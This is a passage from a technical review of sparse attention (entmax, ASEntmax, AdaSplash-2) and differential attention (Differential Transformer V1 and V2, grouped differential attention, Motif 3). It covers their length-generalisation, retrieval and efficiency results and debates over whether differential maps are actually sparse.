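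Vasylenko and colleagues' main test is a recall task. The input lists pairs of keys and values, each two tokens long, and ends with four of the keys. The model must output all four values correctly. They trained small four-layer models on inputs of up to 64 tokens and tested them on inputs up to 1,024 times as long.

| Exact answers, by input length | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
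| Softmax | 97.8% | 80.2% | 34.2% | 3.0% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 98.3% | 90.6% | 74.0% | 26.7% |
| Softmax with the adaptive multiplier | 98.7% | 85.2% | 72.8% | 21.7% |
| 1.5-entmax | 92.7% | 66.8% | 35.8% | 9.3% |
| ASEntmax | 99.6% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.3% |

The result depends on both entmax and the multiplier, which together lose less than five percentage points. Entmax without the multiplier does worse than softmax up to 16,384 tokens, and the multiplier without entmax fails at 65,536.

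These figures are for the best of several training runs, so an average run might do worse. Where possible, Vasylenko and colleagues chose when to stop each run based on its accuracy at eight times the training length. The result also depends heavily on how the models represent position. With rotary encoding, every model in the test failed completely by 512 tokens. The models in the table use a mixture called NAPE, in which half the heads get no information about position and the other half use ALiBi. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the token's distance.

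The ALiBi penalty creates a hard window when combined with entmax, because every token beyond some distance falls below the threshold. If content scores range over 6 points and the penalty is 0.5 per token, no token more than 17 positions back can get any weight from a 1.5-entmax head. A zero in such a head may therefore mean only that the token was far away. The heads without position information have no such window and can still retrieve distant tokens.

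The advantage varied on other tasks. ASEntmax reversed 96.4 per cent of sequences correctly at four times the training length, while softmax reversed none. Every method failed at sorting at eight times the training length. Scalable-Softmax was best at copying, with 95.8 per cent accuracy at 64 times the training length, against 86.6 for ASEntmax and 85.5 for softmax. After training on copying, every ASEntmax head had a negative γ, which suggests that the task benefits from less sparse attention.

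Vasylenko and colleagues also repeated the task that Veličković and colleagues had used to test adaptive temperature, in which a model must find the highest-priority item in a set. On sets of 4,096 items, adaptive temperature had reached 24.9 per cent accuracy, and the best version of ASEntmax reached 62.7. Much of that gain comes from extra sharpness, since Scalable-Softmax reached 44.7 per cent and softmax with a very low fixed temperature reached 43.4. Raising α from 1.5 to 16 increased accuracy from 36.8 to 53.4 per cent, but raising it to 64 reduced accuracy to 28.1. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the decline to attention rows that put all their weight on one token and so pass on no gradient.

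A language model with 420 million parameters, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, found a planted fact in 97.4 per cent of 16,000-token texts when it used ASEntmax, compared with 75.2 per cent for Scalable-Softmax, 1.2 per cent for 1.5-entmax and 0.8 per cent for softmax. On a harder version of the test, even ASEntmax's success rate fell to 25.4 per cent at 8,000 tokens. Perplexity on 16,000-token scientific papers was almost the same with ASEntmax (10.01) as with plain 1.5-entmax (10.07), so a model can predict long texts well and still be unable to find a fact in them.

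### Other ways to get zeros

Statisticians have long estimated unknown values by averaging known ones nearby. For example, they can estimate the price of a house by averaging the prices of similar houses, with the most weight on the most similar. The function that turns distance into weight is called a kernel. Santos and colleagues show that attention does the same thing with value vectors in place of prices, provided queries and keys all have length 1. Softmax then corresponds to the Gaussian kernel, or bell curve, which never reaches zero. Sparsemax corresponds to the Epanechnikov kernel, a parabola that is zero beyond a certain radius, and 1.5-entmax to the biweight kernel, which is the square of that parabola. The threshold τ sets the radius, so the radius for each row depends on that row's scores. They tested these kernels in models with fewer than a billion parameters, using Memory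 Mosaics, a relative of the transformer that meets this condition on length. On simple children's stories, entmax had an advantage in one-layer models, but nearly all the kernels did equally well with twelve layers. On the recall task at 64 times the training length, three runs with 1.5-entmax averaged 23 per cent and the best reached 42, so results can vary a good deal between runs.

In the same framework, top-k attention corresponds to averaging the k nearest neighbours. It applies softmax to the k highest scores in a row and gives all other tokens zero weight, so it keeps the same number of tokens whether two or two hundred are relevant. A small change in scores can also make the weights jump. With k = 2 and scores of 2, 1.5 and 1.49, the weights are 0.62, 0.38 and 0, but if the last score rises to 1.51, the second and third tokens swap weights. Under entmax, a token that crosses the threshold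 starts with almost no weight and gains more as its score rises. In the recall test, keeping the top 32 tokens worked for sequences of up to 256 tokens, but accuracy fell to 6.2 per cent at 1,024. Top-k did better than plain 1.5-entmax at reversing sequences four times the training length, scoring 57.0 per cent against 28.5, but it did not beat ASEntmax.

Top-k attention and block-sparse attention, which keeps or drops whole groups of tokens, are usually meant to save computation or memory. Some models use a fixed pattern, such as a window over the most recent tokens, and never compute the scores outside it, so a zero there doesn't indicate whether a token is relevant. Entmax assigns zero weight only to tokens whose computed scores fall below a threshold. This makes its maps easier to interpret, but the network has to compute every score, including those of tokens that end up with zero weight.

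### Making entmax fast enough to train with

Softmax suits graphics processors well. FlashAttention, the standard program for computing it, loads the keys and values in blocks into a small, fast memory on the chip, keeps a running total of the exponentials, and corrects the output as it goes, so it never stores the whole attention map. Entmax is harder to compute because its threshold depends on which tokens lie above it. Sorting the scores in each row gives the threshold, but sorting long rows is slow on these processors. The main alternative is to guess a threshold, check whether the weights add up to more or less than one, and halve the range of possible values each time, but every check requires another pass over all the keys.

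AdaSplash, a program from 2025, reduced the number of passes with a better guessing method and skipped some blocks of zeros. Its successor, *ADASPLASH-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), usually needs only one or two corrections. It first shifts the rescaled scores in each row so that the highest is 1. Only scores between 0 and 1 can then receive weight. It sorts these into eight bins of equal width, counts the scores in each, and solves for the threshold as if every score lay at the lower edge of its bin. This estimate is never too high and never more than one bin width too low.

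The halved scores for "loudly" are 1, 0.75 and 0.05, which need no shift. The bins round them down to 0.875, 0.75 and 0, which gives a threshold of 0.108. One correction, using the slope and curvature of the total weight, raises it to 0.1789, against an exact value of 0.1790. Computing the first estimate takes the same effort for a row of thousands of tokens, because it uses only the eight counts.

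During the correction, the program also records which 64-by-64 blocks contain any nonzero weights. It skips the other blocks when computing the output and the gradients. A single positive weight among a block's 4,096 prevents skipping, so a map that is almost entirely zero can still save no computation if its positive weights are scattered.

On an Nvidia A6000 processor, AdaSplash-2 matched or beat FlashAttention-2 when more than about 60 per cent of the blocks were empty, and was more than twice as fast when nearly all were. The speedup comes mostly from the gradient computation, since finding the threshold slows the forward pass. Gonçalves and colleagues also timed the programs at text lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, using the share of empty blocks in one layer of a trained model. They picked that layer for its high sparsity, so a whole model would gain less. In their trained model,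 the ALiBi heads were sparse at every length, while the heads without position information were fairly dense at 4,000 tokens and grew sparser in longer texts. Some of the speed therefore comes from ALiBi's distance penalty. They did not compare AdaSplash-2 with FlashAttention-3, which is for newer processors, and they leave an optimised version for running finished models to future work.

### Results with a billion parameters

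Gonçalves and colleagues used the faster program to train language models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. They then extended the larger models to texts of 32,000 tokens. They tested these models on RULER, a set of retrieval, counting and question-answering tasks, and on learning a classification task from examples in the text.

| Average score, 1-billion-parameter models | RULER, 4K tokens | RULER, 32K tokens | Learning from examples, 32K tokens | Short tasks |
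|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, rotary encoding | 51.4 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 49.5 |
| 1.5-entmax, rotary encoding | 49.3 | 23.4 | 39.3 | 49.7 |
| Softmax, NAPE | 48.1 | 36.8 | 46.1 | 49.9 |
| 1.5-entmax, NAPE | 54.7 | 39.4 | 62.2 | 50.2 |

With rotary encoding, entmax scores below softmax on RULER at every length. With NAPE it scores higher, but the results on individual tasks don't suggest that sparse attention is generally better at finding a fact among irrelevant tokens. At 32,000 tokens, entmax's biggest gain is in identifying the most frequent words in a text (45.8 per cent against 3.3 for softmax), which requires combining many tokens. It does worse than softmax on the hardest version of finding a single planted fact (76 against 98 per cent). Its clearest advantage is in learning from examples, which also involves using several parts of the text together.

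One finished softmax model needed little extra training to recover its average score on short tasks after conversion to entmax. Gonçalves and colleagues replaced softmax with entmax in a 1-billion-parameter model that used NAPE, and the score fell from 53.0 to 42.2. It returned to 53.0 after 2 billion more tokens of training, 4 per cent of the original amount, and reached 53.5 after 10 billion. Models trained for the same total of 60 billion tokens scored 53.7 with softmax throughout and 54.4 with entmax throughout. They tested the converted model only on short tasks, and it already had NAPE, the position encoding that works well with entmax. Llama 3 and many other existing models use rotary encoding, so converting them may also require changing how they represent position, which Gonçalves and colleagues expect could take additional training.

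## How does differential attention subtract one map from another?

Differential attention computes two softmax maps in every head and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first, so weight that appears in both maps partly cancels. Entmax, by contrast, removes small weights with a threshold. Tianzhu Ye, Li Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University introduced differential attention in *Differential Transformer* in October 2024. Part of the same team published a second version in January 2026 that keeps the subtraction but changes most of the surrounding design.

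### Two maps in one head

An ordinary head gives each token one query and one key. A differential head computes a query and a key of twice the usual length and cuts each in half, so every token has two of both. The first queries and keys produce one table of scores, the second queries and keys produce another, and softmax turns each table into a map. The head's output is

(softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ / √d) − λ · softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ / √d)) V

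where Q₁, Q₂, K₁ and K₂ hold the queries and keys of all the tokens, V holds their value vectors, d is the length of each half, and λ is a learned number. The expression in the outer brackets is the head's attention map. Both softmax maps apply to the same value vectors, which are also twice the usual length.

A differential attention head has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one, so a differential model of the same size has half as many heads. The 3-billion-parameter model in *Differential Transformer* has 12 heads in each of its 28 layers, where the softmax model has 24. The differential model produces 336 maps for a text instead of 672, though each is the difference of two softmax maps.

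Here is a row of four tokens with λ = 0.5:

| Token | First map | Second map | First minus 0.5 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.025 |
| Row sum | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both softmax rows sum to 1, so the final row sums to 1 − λ. The first token's share of that sum is 0.75, up from 0.40 in the first map. The fourth token gets a negative weight because the second map gives it more than twice the weight that the first map does. The head therefore subtracts a little of that token's value vector from its output. A map with negative weights is called a signed map.

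Subtraction can also change how the tokens rank by weight, which rescaling the scores can't do. In the earlier row, with 0.5 on an irrelevant token, 0.4 on the relevant one and 0.1 on a third, doubling the scores put even more weight on the irrelevant token. If a second map gives the same tokens 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, subtracting half of it leaves 0.20, 0.35 and −0.05, so the relevant token now has the largest weight.

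A final weight is exactly zero only if the first map's weight happens to equal λ times the second's. Differential maps therefore contain small weights of either sign where entmax maps contain zeros, but every score keeps its gradient. In their conference slides on *Differential Transformer*, Ye and colleagues call this sparse in the forward direction and dense in the backward one. The third token in the table has a final weight of only 0.025, but its weight in the first map is 0.20, so raising its score there by 0.1 adds about 0.016 to its final weight. In an ordinary softmax row, the same increase would add only about 0.0026 to a weight of 0.025.

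Subtraction doesn't stop dispersion, at least while the scores stay bounded and λ stays fixed below 1. A token's final weight can't exceed its weight in the first map, and the row sums to 1 − λ, so subtraction can multiply a token's share of the row by at most 1/(1 − λ), which is 5 when λ = 0.8. In the earlier row of 10,000 tokens, the relevant token had a lead of 5 but only 0.015 of the weight. Subtracting 0.8 times an even split raises its share to about 0.073, but the share still tends to zero as the text grows.

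### Where the comparison with headphones stops

Ye and colleagues compare their method to noise-cancelling headphones and differential amplifiers. A differential amplifier outputs the difference between two inputs, which removes the interference they share and keeps whatever differs between them. Similarly, if both softmax maps scatter similar amounts of weight over irrelevant tokens, subtracting one from the other should remove much of that weight.

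Noise-cancelling headphones have a microphone that measures the outside noise, but differential attention has no such measurement. The same token vectors produce both maps, and training adjusts both only to predict the next token. Nothing in that objective requires the second map to contain only noise, and the slides describe the approach as "No human priors. Let the model decide." The second map can put weight on a relevant token, and the subtraction then removes some of that token's weight. It can also single out a token whose content the head needs to subtract, in which case the negative weight is part of the signal.

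The cancellation is also incomplete. An ideal differential amplifier removes everything its inputs share, but with λ = 0.5, a token with a weight of 0.30 in both maps keeps 0.15. If the two maps are identical, the result is the original softmax map multiplied by 1 − λ.

### How the first version sets λ

A single λ applies to all the heads in a layer and to every token. *Differential Transformer* defines it as

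λ = exp(a₁ · b₁) − exp(a₂ · b₂) + λ_init

where a₁, b₁, a₂ and b₂ are learned vectors. Ye and colleagues chose this form so that λ would learn at a similar pace to the rest of the network. The two exponentials roughly cancel at the start, so λ begins near λ_init, which depends on the layer l:

λ_init = 0.8 − 0.6 · exp(−0.3(l − 1))

This gives 0.20 in the first layer, 0.36 in the second, 0.62 in the fifth, 0.76 in the tenth and almost exactly 0.80 in the last of 28. Early layers therefore start close to ordinary softmax, while deep layers subtract much more. With λ = 0.8, the final row in the table above would be 0.36, 0.02, −0.08 and −0.10. Training can then raise or lower λ, and the formula doesn't keep it between 0 and 1.

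Before combining the heads, the model divides each head's output vector by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average of its squared entries, because the heads' outputs can otherwise differ widely in size. It then multiplies the result by 1 − λ_init. Ye and colleagues show that this fixed multiplier keeps the gradients about as large as in an ordinary transformer, so the same training settings work for both.

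Normalisation rescales the head's output to a standard size, so only the relative sizes of the weights in a row matter. The row in the table sums to 0.5, but the output isn't half the size of an ordinary head's. For the same reason, a head in the first version can't bring its output close to zero by making all its weights small.

### Matching larger models

Ye and colleagues trained differential and softmax models with 830 million to 13.1 billion parameters and fitted a curve to the losses of each kind. According to these curves, a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters matches a softmax model with about 11 billion, and one with 7.8 billion matches one with 13.1 billion. They trained each model on only 10 billion tokens, or about 1.5 per parameter for the 6.8-billion-parameter model, so the comparison covers an early stage of training.

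In a second, much longer comparison, Ye and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on about 360 billion tokens and measured the loss every 40 billion. In the fitted curves, the differential model's loss at 160 billion tokens matched the softmax model's at 251 billion. On a set of standard short tasks, the differential model scored only slightly higher, averaging 56.2 per cent against 55.4 without examples in the prompt and 58.0 against 56.4 with five.

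They also trained a differential model on a trillion tokens. It averaged 60.6 per cent on the same tasks, compared with 57.5 and 56.8 for two published softmax models of similar size trained on as many tokens. This comparison is weaker evidence because other teams trained the softmax models with their own data and settings.

The extra map slows training. On Nvidia H100 processors, the differential models processed 6 to 12 per cent fewer tokens per second than the softmax models.

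### Finding facts among distractors

In the "magic numbers" test, the softmax model struggled as the number of planted facts grew, while the differential model's accuracy levelled off:

| Accuracy in texts of 4,000 tokens | 1 fact, 1 asked for | 2 facts, 2 asked for | 4 facts, 2 asked for | 6 facts, 2 asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Differential | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

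Ye and colleagues then trained both models on a further 1.5 billion tokens to handle texts of 64,000 tokens, and asked them to retrieve one of eight numbers placed in the text. At the full length, accuracy averaged 0.52 for softmax and 0.86 for differential attention. The largest gap, 0.12 against 0.88, appeared when the requested number was a quarter of the way into the text. Both models were always right when it was at the very end. As the text got longer, the softmax model's average accuracy fell to 0.50 at a middle length, recovered to 0.78 and then fell again, although Ye and colleagues describe the decline as gradual. Each combination of length and position had only 50 samples.

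They also measured how much weight the models put on the answer and on irrelevant text, with the fact at five positions:

| Position of the fact | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on answer, softmax | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Weight on answer, differential | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Weight on noise, softmax | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
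| Weight on noise, differential | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Differential attention puts nine or ten times more weight on the answer than softmax does when the fact is in the first half of the text, and more than four times more when it is near the end. This fits the accuracy results, since the softmax model also did worst on early facts. The noise figures are harder to interpret because a differential map can contain negative weights. If the total keeps the signs, weights of 0.10 and −0.09 on two irrelevant tokens add up to 0.01, although neither is small. Kong, Jang and Kwak took absolute values in their measurements, which prevents this cancellation.

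Differential attention also improved results on other tasks that depend on the context. When the models had to learn a classification task from many examples in the prompt, it raised average accuracy by 5.2 to 21.6 per cent, depending on the dataset. Accuracy also varied less when the order of the examples changed. In another test, GPT-4o checked summaries and answers for statements that the source text didn't support. With differential attention, the share without such errors rose on all six datasets, by 7 to 19 percentage points. Each dataset had 100 samples, so a gap of 7 points could easily be chance, but chance is less likely to explain gains on all six.

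### Smaller scores

In a differential head, a weight can be close to zero because two moderate weights cancel, so the scores needn't be as widely spread as in a softmax head. Ye and colleagues recorded the scores of both 3-billion-parameter models on 400,000 tokens. The largest score was 318.0 in the softmax model and 38.8 in the differential model, and the medians were 5.4 and 3.3. The largest value in the layers' outputs was also lower in the differential model, at about 1,688 compared with 3,609.

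Smaller extremes should make quantisation easier. Ye and colleagues rounded the attention scores to fewer bits and tested the models on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. At 6 bits, the differential model kept most of its accuracy, while the softmax model's accuracy fell considerably. At 4 bits, the differential model was about 25 per cent more accurate than the softmax model, and about as accurate as the softmax model at 6 bits. Ye and colleagues rounded only the scores, whereas Bondarenko and colleagues had rounded a whole model.

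### Does the gain come from the subtraction?

A differential model has fewer, wider heads and an extra normalisation step, and either could affect the results. Ye and colleagues therefore trained several variants with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Variant | Heads | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 16 | 3.087 |
| Softmax, wider heads | 8 | 3.088 |
| Softmax, wider heads, per-head normalisation | 8 | 3.086 |
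| Differential | 8 | 3.062 |
| Differential, no per-head normalisation | 8 | 3.122 |
| Differential, λ_init = 0.8 in every layer | 8 | 3.065 |
| Differential, λ_init = 0.5 in every layer | 8 | 3.066 |

Neither wider heads nor normalisation improves softmax attention much, so the 0.025 improvement in loss (about 2.5 per cent in perplexity) must involve the subtraction. But without normalisation, the differential model does worse than every softmax variant, which Ye and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The starting value of λ makes little difference.

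They also measured the loss separately on two groups of tokens. On tokens that complete a phrase already seen in the context, where the model can copy the answer, the loss fell from 0.898 to 0.880. On the remaining tokens it fell from 3.272 to 3.247, a larger drop in absolute terms but a smaller one in proportion. This suggests that better recall from the context is only part of the gain.

An independent retest was less favourable. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) compares many proposed changes with an ordinary transformer, taking into account the random variation expected between runs. At 1.2 billion parameters, differential attention scored significantly below the ordinary model on a set of standard tasks (z = −2.45). Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax also did slightly worse than the ordinary model. The retest used a context of 1,024 tokens, where there is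 less irrelevant text to cancel, so it doesn't contradict the retrieval results at 4,000 or 64,000 tokens. But it does cast doubt on whether differential attention improves language models in general.

### Version 2 shares the keys and values

*Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) redesigned the method for large training runs. The first version generates text slowly because it has to load the values from memory twice, and loading keys and values usually takes longer than the arithmetic during generation. It also needs a custom version of FlashAttention to run efficiently, because its values are longer than its queries.

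The second version starts from grouped-query attention, a common arrangement in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. It doubles the number of query heads and leaves the number of key and value heads unchanged. It then pairs query heads that share keys and values, and subtracts one head of each pair from the other. The two maps in a pair therefore differ only in their queries, whereas in the first version they also had different keys. Standard FlashAttention can compute this, and Ye and colleagues report that text generation is as fast as with an ordinary transformer. The extra queries need extra parameters, which Ye and colleagues take from other parts of the network.

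Each token and each head now has its own λ. The network multiplies the token's vector by a learned vector and passes the result through a sigmoid, a function whose output always lies between 0 and 1:

λ = sigmoid(x · w)

This replaces the exponentials and the starting values for each layer. It also changes the map's row sums. In the first version, every row in every head of a layer has the same sum, but in the second, the sum 1 − λ can be 0.9 in one row and 0.1 in the next. The second version also drops the per-head normalisation, so these differences affect the size of the output.

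### Why normalisation magnifies a flat row

Ye and colleagues removed the normalisation because it made large training runs unstable. They trace the problem to heads that spread their weight evenly. Suppose a row gives weights a₁ to aₙ to n value vectors, each with an RMS of 1, and suppose that the vectors are uncorrelated. The output is the sum of each vector times its weight. When one squares this sum and averages over its entries, the products of different vectors average out to zero, which leaves only the squared weights:

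RMS of the output = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

The square root of the sum of the squared weights is 1 if one token has all the weight. It is about 0.67 for the softmax row for "loudly", which has weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.09. If all n tokens have a weight of 1/n, the squares sum to n × 1/n² = 1/n, and the square root is 1/√n.

With 8,192 tokens, an even split of attention shrinks the output to about 0.011. Normalisation multiplies it by √8,192, or about 90, to bring it back to 1, and multiplies the gradients that flow back through the head by the same factor. Normalisation therefore most amplifies the heads that spread their attention evenly. Subtracting a second even split shrinks the output by a further factor of 1 − λ, so normalisation magnifies it more, but the first version's fixed multiplier of 1 − λ_init roughly offsets this extra magnification.

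The factor of 90 is a worst case. Value vectors in a real model usually share a component that survives averaging, so the output shrinks less. Still, when Ye and colleagues trained the first version at high learning rates, its gradients grew more than those of an ordinary transformer in the later stages and fluctuated more, as expected. After they removed the normalisation, the gradients were about as large as in the ordinary model.

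Removing normalisation from the first version had raised the loss to 3.122. Ye and colleagues say the first version needed normalisation mainly because of its double-length values and its single λ for all tokens, and the second version has neither. Without normalisation, the size of the output can range from nearly 0 to √2. When λ is close to 1, the size approaches √2 if the two maps each put all their weight on a different token, and 0 if the maps are alike. A head can now add almost nothing, which Ye and colleagues say helps to eliminate attention sinks.

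### What is known about version 2 so far

Ye and colleagues tested the second version on ordinary models and on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. After a trillion training tokens, the loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than with softmax, about the same gain as the first version showed at 1.4 billion parameters. They also saw fewer sudden jumps in the loss and smaller extreme values. These results came from unfinished runs and include no retrieval tests or measurements of the attention maps. Ye and colleagues promised a more formal report once the experiments were complete, but none appears to have come out as of October 2026.

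They also describe four variants, without giving figures. All four had a higher loss than the second version:

| Variant | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Subtracting heads with different keys and values | Much less stable |
| Subtracting the full second map, with no λ | About as stable, but outputs are too small at the start |
| Using λ without the sigmoid | Less stable, since λ has no upper limit |
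| Softmax with 1.5 times as many heads | Not reported |

The first variant fails because subtracting the outputs of two heads with different value vectors isn't the same as subtracting one map from another, so weight on the same irrelevant token doesn't cancel. The last variant has as many parameters as the second version, which suggests that the gain doesn't come simply from larger attention layers.

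An ordinary transformer with twice as many heads could in principle learn the same subtraction. Each head's output matrix determines how its result enters the rest of the network, so if the matrices of two heads were exact negatives of each other, the model would subtract one result from the other. Ye and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce such a pair. Building the subtraction in also saves about a quarter of the attention parameters that this larger model would need.

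### Fewer heads for the second map

The original method divides its computation equally between the two maps. In October 2025, *Grouped Differential Attention*, by Lim, Lee and colleagues at the Korean company Motif Technologies, proposed using fewer heads for the second map and letting several first-map heads share each one. The paper calls the first-map heads "signal" heads and the second-map heads "noise" heads, although nothing in training enforces those roles here either.

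Lim and colleagues trained models with about 0.9 billion parameters and 48 heads, varying the ratio of signal to noise heads. With equal numbers, the average score on seven benchmarks was 36.8. It rose to 37.1 with three signal heads for every noise head and fell to 36.1 with eleven. Ratios of 2:1 and 5:1 scored slightly below the equal split, so the benefit of 3:1 may just be variation between runs. In a second experiment, they enlarged a small trained model and found that a ratio of 4:1 worked best, scoring 2.5 per cent above the equal split. The 4:1 model had 40 heads and the others had 32, which could explain some of the difference. Neither experiment included an ordinary softmax model, and they left an analysis of the attention maps to future work.

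Motif Technologies has since used the method in released models, beginning with the 12.7-billion-parameter model in *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025). The largest is Motif 3, with 314 billion parameters, of which 13.2 billion are active for each token. *Motif 3* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes attention layers with 64 signal heads and 16 noise heads that share keys and values. The model uses a sigmoid to compute a separate λ for each token and signal head. These choices match the second version of differential attention, though the report cites only the 2024 paper.

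Chung and colleagues found that, in smaller models of about 10 billion parameters, this attention layer reached a loss of 3.2 with 9.2 per cent fewer training tokens than a softmax layer that compresses keys and values in the same way. The Motif 3 layer also has a gate that can turn down each part of its output, so subtraction may not account for the whole reduction. The company distributes Motif 3 through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so other researchers can examine its maps. Motif 3 scored 72.3 on a benchmark that requires combining information from several long documents, while five other recent models scored between 68.0 and 80.3. Those models differ from it in size, data and training as well as in attention.

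## Are the maps of differential attention cleaner?

*Differential Transformer* credits subtraction with removing attention noise, and its conclusion calls the resulting pattern "much sparser". Ye and colleagues hoped to use this sparsity to compress the keys and values that a model keeps in memory. *Differential Attention Unlocks Complementary EEG and Speech Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026), which applies the method to speech and brain recordings, still calls the difference "an overall sparse attention map". Ye and colleagues were more cautious when they announced the second version, writing that differential attention can reach a sparsity "comparable to the baseline" with smaller scores.

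By then, Kong and colleagues had measured the maps directly. The original weights weren't public, so they trained their own differential model with 0.4 billion parameters on about 30 billion tokens. That is a seventh of the size of the model behind the original retrieval results and a twelfth of its training. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that models of other sizes may behave differently.

### Where the two maps agree

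Subtraction can remove noise only if the two softmax maps in a head put similar weight on irrelevant tokens and different weight on relevant ones. Kong and colleagues compared the two maps of each head using correlation, cosine distance (which compares the directions of two lists of numbers) and Jensen-Shannon divergence (which compares two probability distributions). The maps were very similar over all tokens, but much less similar over the 5 per cent of tokens with the most weight in each text.

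That is the pattern we would expect from cancellation, but the tokens with the most weight aren't necessarily the relevant ones, because attention sinks get a lot of weight too. Correlation also tends to fall within any narrow range of the data, so the other two measures are better evidence.

*Contrastive Attention Mitigates Spectral Bias in Spiking Transformers* (2026) proves that subtraction always raises the signal-to-noise ratio if both maps share the same background noise, spread almost evenly over the tokens. Subtraction cancels such noise by construction, so the proof can't show that trained maps behave this way. The overlap that Kong and colleagues measured gives the assumption some support, but they also found that a good deal of weight remains after subtraction.

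### Fewer near-zero weights, more weight on the answer

Kong and colleagues used the absolute values of the attention weights, rescaling them to sum to one when they computed entropy. They found that differential maps were less sparse than softmax maps outside the bottom layers. A substantial fraction of the differential weights had become negative instead of fading to zero, and the relative size of these negative weights generally grew in higher layers.

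The formula for λ may explain why. A token's final weight is negative when the second map gives it more than 1/λ times the weight that the first map does. At the starting values of λ, this threshold is five times in the first layer but only about 1.25 times in the deepest ones. So in a deep layer, a small difference between the maps is enough to make a weight negative, unless training has moved λ far from its starting value.

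These results don't contradict the larger weight on planted answers that *Differential Transformer* reported. For example, a differential row of nine tokens with λ = 0.8, whose weights sum to 0.2, could give the answer 0.20, four irrelevant tokens 0.05 each, and the other four −0.05 each. A softmax row for the same tokens could give the answer 0.10, a sink 0.83, and the remaining seven tokens 0.01 each.

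| Row | Answer | Irrelevant tokens together | Effective number | Weights smaller than 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 7 of 9 |
| Differential, divided by its sum | 1.00 | 0 | undefined | 0 of 9 |
| Differential, absolute values | 0.33 | 0.67 | 7.6 | 0 of 9 |
| Differential, lowest weight subtracted | 0.38 | 0.62 | 4.6 | 4 of 9 |

Under any normalisation, the differential row gives the answer more weight than the softmax row does. It is also less sharp wherever its entropy is defined, because the softmax row's sharpness comes from the weight it puts on the sink.

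The noise figure depends much more on the method, and ranges from zero to two thirds of the weight for the same differential row. The main text of *Differential Transformer* describes its weights only as normalised, so its noise figure of 0.01 could reflect small weights, cancelling signs or both. The answer and the noise don't account for the whole row. When the answer is at the end of the text, they add up to 0.41 in the differential model and 0.58 in the softmax model. If the normalised weights sum to one, more than half of the differential weight lies on tokens in neither group.

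The last line of the table uses the method that Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025) used in *Integral Transformer*, a paper on a rival design. They also found that differential maps have a higher entropy than softmax maps, but their method subtracts the lowest weight in a row from every weight, which exaggerates the spread when some weights are negative. Suppose a row of 100 tokens has one weight of 0.9, one of −0.1 and 98 zeros. Its effective number is 1.4 when calculated from absolute values. Subtracting the lowest weight adds 0.1 to every weight, including the 98 zeros, and the effective number becomes 87. Their result therefore adds only a little support to the finding of Kong and colleagues.

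### What a negative weight does

When a token's weight is negative, the head subtracts a multiple of its value vector instead of leaving it out, as a weight of zero would. Suppose the value vectors of "Mary" and "John" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Weights of 0.5 and 0 give an output of (0.5, 0), and weights of 0.5 and −0.3 give (0.5, −0.3). If later layers turn the second number into a preference for the word "John", the negative weight lowers that preference compared with a weight of zero.

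Kong and colleagues show a case like this from indirect object identification, a test with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Their differential model gave the repeated name a negative weight, while the softmax model gave it a large positive one. In sarcastic sentences, the negative weights fell on the expression that the writer didn't mean literally. Kong and colleagues picked these examples by hand. They don't count how often the pattern occurs or change the weights to see whether the model's answer depends on them.

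A softmax head averages value vectors using positive weights, so the average itself can't subtract one vector from another. The layer as a whole can subtract, because each head multiplies its average by an output matrix, which can reverse signs, before adding the result to the rest of the network. For example, a weight of 0.3 on "John" has the same effect as a weight of −0.3 if the output matrix reverses John's value vector. Ye and colleagues note that pairs of ordinary heads could in theory learn the whole differential operation this way. Lu et al. (2025) conclude in *ZeroS Linear Attention* that attention with strictly positive weights can't subtract within a single layer, but this is true only of the weighted average.

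A large weight in a softmax map may therefore mark a token whose content the head removes, but the map would not show the removal. Kong and colleagues found a hint of this when they compared their differential model's weights with those of a softmax model, layer by layer. The weights correlated much more strongly with the signs dropped. The two models seem to single out similar tokens, and the differential map adds some information about which ones the model subtracts.

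The sign of a token's weight still doesn't fully determine how the token affects the output. Weights of 0.5 and −0.5 make two value vectors reinforce each other if they point in opposite directions, but nearly cancel if they are almost equal. The output matrix can also reverse the head's result, so that the model's output favours the token with the negative weight. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that judging a token's contribution requires the length of its value vector. For a signed map, one also needs the vector's direction.

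### More varied heads and a learned λ

Kong and colleagues attribute the success of differential attention to negative weights, less repetition among heads, and easier training, rather than to sparsity.

Kong and colleagues measured repetition by comparing the maps and outputs of different heads. Both varied more between heads in the differential model than in the softmax model. Differential models have fewer, wider heads, so to check whether this explained the difference, they also trained a softmax model with half the usual number of heads, each twice as wide. Its maps were as repetitive as those of the standard softmax model.

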